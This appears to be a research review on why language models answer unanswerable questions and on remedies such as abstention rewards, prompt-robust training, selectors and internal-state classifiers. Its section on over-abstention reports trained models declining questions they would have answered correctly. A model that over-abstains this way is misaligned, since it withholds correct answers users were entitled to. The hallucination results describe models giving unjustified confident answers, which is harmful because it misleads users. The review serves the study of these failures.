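Nguyen and colleagues examined why models answer questions when they have no basis for an answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The unanswerable questions came from three datasets. Some have no definite answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and others require several documents, one of which is missing.

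The researchers measured the model's inclination just before it produced its first token. They identified tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The margin is then

Δ = score of the top answering token − score of the top declining token,

where the scores are the z values that the software converts into probabilities. If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the top answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the top declining token.

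In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or decline. The margin was usually higher for answerable questions (average AUROC 0.81), but it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable ones. The models' internal states therefore carried information about which questions had no answer, but often not enough to make the models decline.

To locate the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the other main type of component in these networks. A gate at 0 turns its component off, and a gate at 1 leaves it on. The procedure had three steps:

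1. An optimization program adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, the program added pressure to open every gate, and in a separate run added pressure to close every gate.
3. The researchers kept the components whose gates resisted the pressure.

These components made up 2% to 12% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. Nguyen and colleagues call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favored declining. They therefore describe a model that builds up a tendency to answer and then doesn't correct it enough.

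The interventions only partly support this description. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold reduced unnecessary refusals almost to zero. This alone does not show better judgment, because a model that answered every question would also have no unnecessary refusals. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components, even a thousandfold, left the rate of answers to unanswerable questions largely unchanged.

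The labels may be part of the reason. According to the paper's derivation, the optimization tends to close a gate if its component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Such a component favors answering more strongly when the model should decline. The label "abstention-promoting" therefore seems wrong for it, and it is unclear why strengthening it would prevent false answers.

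Nguyen and colleagues got a result more useful for monitoring by training a small classifier on the activity of these components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the margin, and it made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary refusals. The gains carried over to datasets it hadn't trained on, and were similar in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. Adding the components' contributions into a single margin apparently loses information that a classifier can still use.

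### What these results imply for larger systems

The classifier predicts whether a question has an answer, not whether the model's answer is true. The Balfour question is answerable, so the correct decision in this experiment would be to answer it, whether the model then wrote "Campbell-Bannerman" or "Asquith". A classifier could therefore make every decision correctly and still catch no known-answer errors. It would be more useful for underspecified questions such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", where the model ought to ask for the missing information.

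Researchers can show that a component of an open model affects its behavior by changing the component and observing what happens, but this doesn't establish that a frontier system contains a component with the same role. The pattern appears in five model families, so it is less likely to be an accident of one developer's methods. However, most of the models tested are small, and the largest frontier systems differ from them in training as well as size. Anthropic's work on Claude shows that researchers can study such signals in a commercial model, but they usually need the developer's cooperation because outsiders can't read a closed model's internal state.

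Reasoning models pose a further difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin before the first token and limited replies to 256 tokens. A model that reasons at length may initially favour an answer but decline to give it after finding a contradiction, or it may find the missing fact through a web search. The margin before the first token would then be a poor guide to the final answer. A monitor would have to track the signal throughout the reasoning, and testers would have to show separately that it still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at the end.

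## Trials of remedies

If one weakness causes both prompt sensitivity and confident hallucination, a remedy for either should also reduce the other. Most trials measure only one of the two, but some report enough figures to partly test this.

### Training on several wordings

The simplest remedy for prompt sensitivity is to train a model on several wordings of each task, so that fewer wordings are unfamiliar. Sadrieh tried this with four open models that had not been instruction-tuned, training them on about 417,000 examples from 48 datasets. The tests covered new questions from those datasets and 11 other datasets with different tasks and their own wordings. The main score, Rouge-L, measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer.

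The table gives the average spread in Rouge-L points, calculated from the thesis's appendix. "One" is the average for three models, each trained on a single wording per dataset, and "several" is a model trained on a random mixture of wordings. The table covers only wordings that have the same reference answer.

| Model | Training tasks, one | Training tasks, several | New tasks, one | New tasks, several |
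|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.8 | 6.2 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.8 | 7.0 | 15.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 18.3 | 14.6 | 13.1 |

On the training tasks, where the second group had practiced every wording in the test, the spread fell by about two-thirds or more in three of the four models. On new tasks with new wordings, it fell by 10% to 41%. This is some of the better evidence that familiarity matters, because Sadrieh chose which wordings the models practiced. But the new wordings always came with new tasks, so either could explain the smaller drop.

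Training on varied wordings also raised the average score on new tasks by 2 to 6 points. Some of this gain could come from extra training, since a model that sees five wordings of each example takes five times as many steps. However, Sadrieh reports that longer training didn't help in early tests. Each training run took six to ten hours, using one high-end processor for the small models and four for the 8B models. The trained models need no more compute to answer than before.

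### When wordings pull in different directions

Sadrieh suspected that the wordings interfere with one another during training. For each wording, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to make the reference answer more probable. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. That is less than the 94% expected if the signs of five gradients were random (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵).

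The proposed remedy, Prompt-TIES, keeps the usual training objective but combines the gradients differently:

1. For each wording, it sets the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up what remains and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the entries with that sign.

If four wordings produce gradients of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3 for a parameter, ordinary averaging changes the parameter by 0.15 and Prompt-TIES changes it by 0.3, before scaling by the learning rate. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of gradient entries in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate. Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE both need memory for a separate gradient per wording.

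Two of the baselines add a training objective. PPCL penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities under different wordings. CoIN pulls together the hidden states of equivalent prompts and pushes apart those of different questions. These results cover all wordings of the new tasks. "Variance" is the conditional local variance described earlier, which measures how much a single question's score changes with its wording.

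| Training | Llama 1B mean | Llama 1B spread | Llama 1B variance | Qwen 0.6B mean | Qwen 0.6B spread | Qwen 0.6B variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 48.2 | 32.6 | 0.128 | 51.7 | 26.0 | 0.136 |
| Several, mixed | 52.2 | 31.4 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 19.6 | 0.124 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 26.0 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 27.4 | 0.143 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 20.4 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 22.6 | 0.130 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 29.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 18.3 | 0.056 |
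| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 24.9 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 18.1 | 0.056 |

Compared with mixed training, gradient merging roughly halved the variance without raising the mean. This can happen if some answers become consistently right and others consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions correctly under half the wordings. If training makes it always right on five questions and always wrong on the other five, the variance across wordings falls from 0.25 to zero, but accuracy stays at 50%. Users would see just as many errors, and rephrasing a question would no longer expose them.

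Sadrieh inspected six questions and found that Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to four of them under every wording, though one of those four answers was wrong. But these were the six questions on which the mixed-training model's answers had varied most, so almost any other model would have looked steadier on them.

It is also unclear what the method made more stable. Under likelihood scoring, which takes the most probable permitted answer, the variance hardly changed on Qwen3-0.6B (0.064 to 0.063) and fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 on Llama. A model whose preferred answer depended less on the prompt's wording should have varied less under this scoring too. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring hides sensitivity, and it does leave out how a model phrases its answer.

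The benefit mostly disappeared in the 8B models. For these, Sadrieh used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and suspects that merging works poorly with it. Since both small models had full training and both large ones had LoRA, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

### Forcing the model to treat prompts alike

The failures of PPCL and CoIN are informative because each method targets a proposed cause. On Llama 3.2 1B, PPCL made the output probabilities under different training wordings more alike than mixed training did, but on new tasks it made them slightly less alike. The model had learned to give consistent outputs for particular wordings, and this consistency did not carry over.

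CoIN is relevant to the theory of Liu and Chu, who attribute prompt sensitivity to the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts. Standard CoIN compares hidden states at the end of the answer, but Sadrieh also tried comparing them at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. The hidden states of equivalent prompts then became much more alike, relative to those of different questions, than under any other method, but the answers were no more consistent or accurate. Liu and Chu reduced sensitivity by forcing hidden states to match exactly at one layer, but making them similar at the last layer doesn't seem to be enough.

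### Averaging over prompts

A user or developer can also ask the question in several ways and take the most common answer, without changing the model. *Ask Me Anything*, a 2022 method that Sadrieh describes but does not test, replaces the vote with weak supervision, a technique that estimates how far to trust each prompt without needing the right answers. It can do better than one carefully tuned prompt. But five wordings take about five times as much computation for every question, and the model remains just as sensitive to wording when someone asks only once.

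Whether voting helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose there are only two plausible answers and the results under five wordings are independent. A majority vote is then right 84% of the time if each wording has a 70% chance of producing the right answer, but only 16% of the time if each has a 30% chance. Voting would therefore correct the error for someone who happened to pick the one bad wording of the Balfour question. But for the unstable errors that Kim and colleagues collected, fewer than one in five paraphrases of a typical question produced the right answer, so a vote would usually return the wrong answer and make it appear better supported.

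Few studies have measured the effects of averaging. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested it on models that control robots, using 20 rephrasings of each instruction. Averaging reduced calibration error, and more rephrasings generally reduced it further. This fits Cox and colleagues' finding that sampling across paraphrases makes a text model's uncertainty more informative, but the robot result doesn't show that averaging corrects wrong answers.

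### Searching for a steadier prompt

In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for classifying medical records by having a language model repeatedly rewrite them. One search kept the prompt with the highest accuracy, while the other gave equal weight to accuracy and a low flip rate (the share of answers that change when the prompt is paraphrased). They ran both searches on three tasks with three models, including Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 4.5.

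The joint search gave a lower flip rate in eight of the nine combinations and lower accuracy in seven. With Llama 4 Maverick, on the yes-or-no question of whether a patient's chart supports a request, the flip rate dropped from 31% to 4% and accuracy from 63% to 53%. A prompt that made the model say "yes" to everything would have a flip rate of zero, so steadiness gained by losing accuracy isn't worth much. The result was better with Claude Haiku 4.5 on judging whether responses were correct, where the flip rate fell from 9% to 2% and accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Each search used only 50 examples, apparently both to choose the prompt and to report the result.

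### Rewarding "I don't know"

Remedies for guessing change what a model gains by abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and the researchers varied the reward r for "I don't know".

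A model that is right with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining is better when p is below (1 + r) / 2. The table shows this threshold and the results, in percent, for IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B on four-option medical exam questions.

| Reward r | Threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
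| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of the pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 there is never a reason to abstain, and neither model did. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right. If it could not tell which ones, it would maximize its reward by answering everything at a threshold of 37.5% and nothing at 65%, which is nearly what it did.

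Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with rewards for abstention, but their comparison is weak evidence for an effect of size. Although Qwen kept more of its right answers, it started with an accuracy of 67.5%, above even the highest threshold. The two models also come from different developers, and the tests had only about 100 questions.

The method failed in a different way on mathematics problems without listed options. Granite almost never output "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. Errors still fell from 54% to 34%, because the model got better at solving the problems.

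To get around this, the researchers first taught Granite to abstain by replacing a random 30% of the correct answers in its training data with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the untrained model's errors for a loss of about 10 points in accuracy. Compared with the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which got 66% right and 34% wrong, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems.

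### The cost of over-abstention

Over-abstention means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. For example, Qwen3-4B got 65.4% of the medical questions right and 27.3% wrong when it could choose "I don't know" but had no special training. After training with a reward of 0.3, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong. For every 100 questions, the training removed about 17 wrong answers and about 17 right ones.

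Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score falls slightly, from 65.4 − 27.3 = 38.1 to 48.0 − 10.3 = 37.7. If a wrong answer loses three points, the score rises from −16.5 to 17.1. The paper's headline result, a fall in errors from 32.5% to 10.3%, compares the trained model with one that had no option to abstain, which makes the training look more effective than it was.

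Qwen did better than random abstention would have, which would have lost about 24 right answers to prevent 10 errors. But abstention can be much better targeted than Qwen's was. GPT-5-mini lost few right answers by abstaining on SimpleQA, although those questions were much harder for it, which makes it easier to abstain without losing right answers.

### Learning to abstain or learning to select

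A separate program can also decide whether to show a model's answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Under their scoring, with a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above τ.

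The selector was an adapted copy of the original model, trained to predict which answers were right. Its training data were 8,000 answers from the original model, four to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Another 500 questions were used to convert its scores into realistic probabilities. The baseline was the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, calibrated on the same 500 questions.

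At a threshold of 65%, both methods answered about 40 of every 100 new TriviaQA questions. The baseline got about 31 right and 9 wrong, and the selector about 34 right and 7 wrong. At 85%, the baseline answered two questions out of 2,000, while the selector answered 21% with an error rate of 11%. Averaged over both thresholds, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. Unlike the reward for abstention, the selector reduced errors without losing right answers.

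Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious. The original model, with the threshold stated in its prompt, gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions. The best of the four trained versions gave about 22 right and 6 wrong, but it scored lower on average than the simple calibrated baseline. The training variations that Terven and colleagues tested made no reliable difference, since their effects changed direction between repeated runs.

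They point out a weakness in the reward that resembles Granite's trouble with mathematics. Training compares each sampled response with the others to the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing about caution.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, which used 504 questions while the selector used 2,000. Each training run took about 40 minutes for the selector instead of two hours, though preparing the shared answers took almost two hours more. The selector also adds a scoring step after every answer when in use.

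The selector lost this advantage on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. There, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and its average score was slightly below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Rigid grading was part of the reason. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these brought the score closer to zero but not above it. The selector therefore generalised imperfectly, even between two similar datasets.

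### Whether abstention survives rewording

No one seems to have published a trial that trains a language model to abstain, then rewords the questions and checks whether the model still abstains on the same ones. Jha and colleagues and Terven and colleagues did not reword their questions, and Sadrieh did not measure confidence or abstention.

In the experiments with invented biographies, Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn to refuse because of a question's template. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the abstention rate rose by 34.5 points when the prompt offered an "unknown" option. Replacing that label with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. Unless the rest of the prompt made the option's purpose clear, some of these models may have been choosing a spare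 option rather than reporting a lack of knowledge.

The way a possible answer is presented also affects how often models abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when a user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often than with no suggested answer. When the suggestion came as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, Gemma abstained 32 points less often. These prompts differ in more than wording, since the insistent user also asks the model to confirm the claim.

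The closest work to the missing trial is on models that answer questions about images. *Dr. No* (2026) strengthens internal features associated with abstention and tests several phrasings of the "unanswerable" option. The combined score for answerable and unanswerable questions improved by 3.3 to 3.6 points with every phrasing. This is encouraging, but the test varied only the name of the option, not the wording of the questions.

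Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, used prompt sensitivity as a reason to abstain, with a program that blocked answers scoring poorly on a combination of agreement between samples, stability under paraphrase, and overlap with the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually picked one and kept to it across paraphrases, so the program let through an unjustified answer to seven of ten questions. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors, but made each model decline one of ten answerable questions. The groups are small and the models old, but the instruction worked on errors that did not change with the wording, which suggests that at least some unjustified answers have little to do with prompt sensitivity.

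All the training trials described here used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. So did *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which tested another method of training for prompt robustness on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The trials on closed models used methods that leave the parameters unchanged: better prompts, filters, or the check in which Kalai and colleagues had frontier models answer twice.
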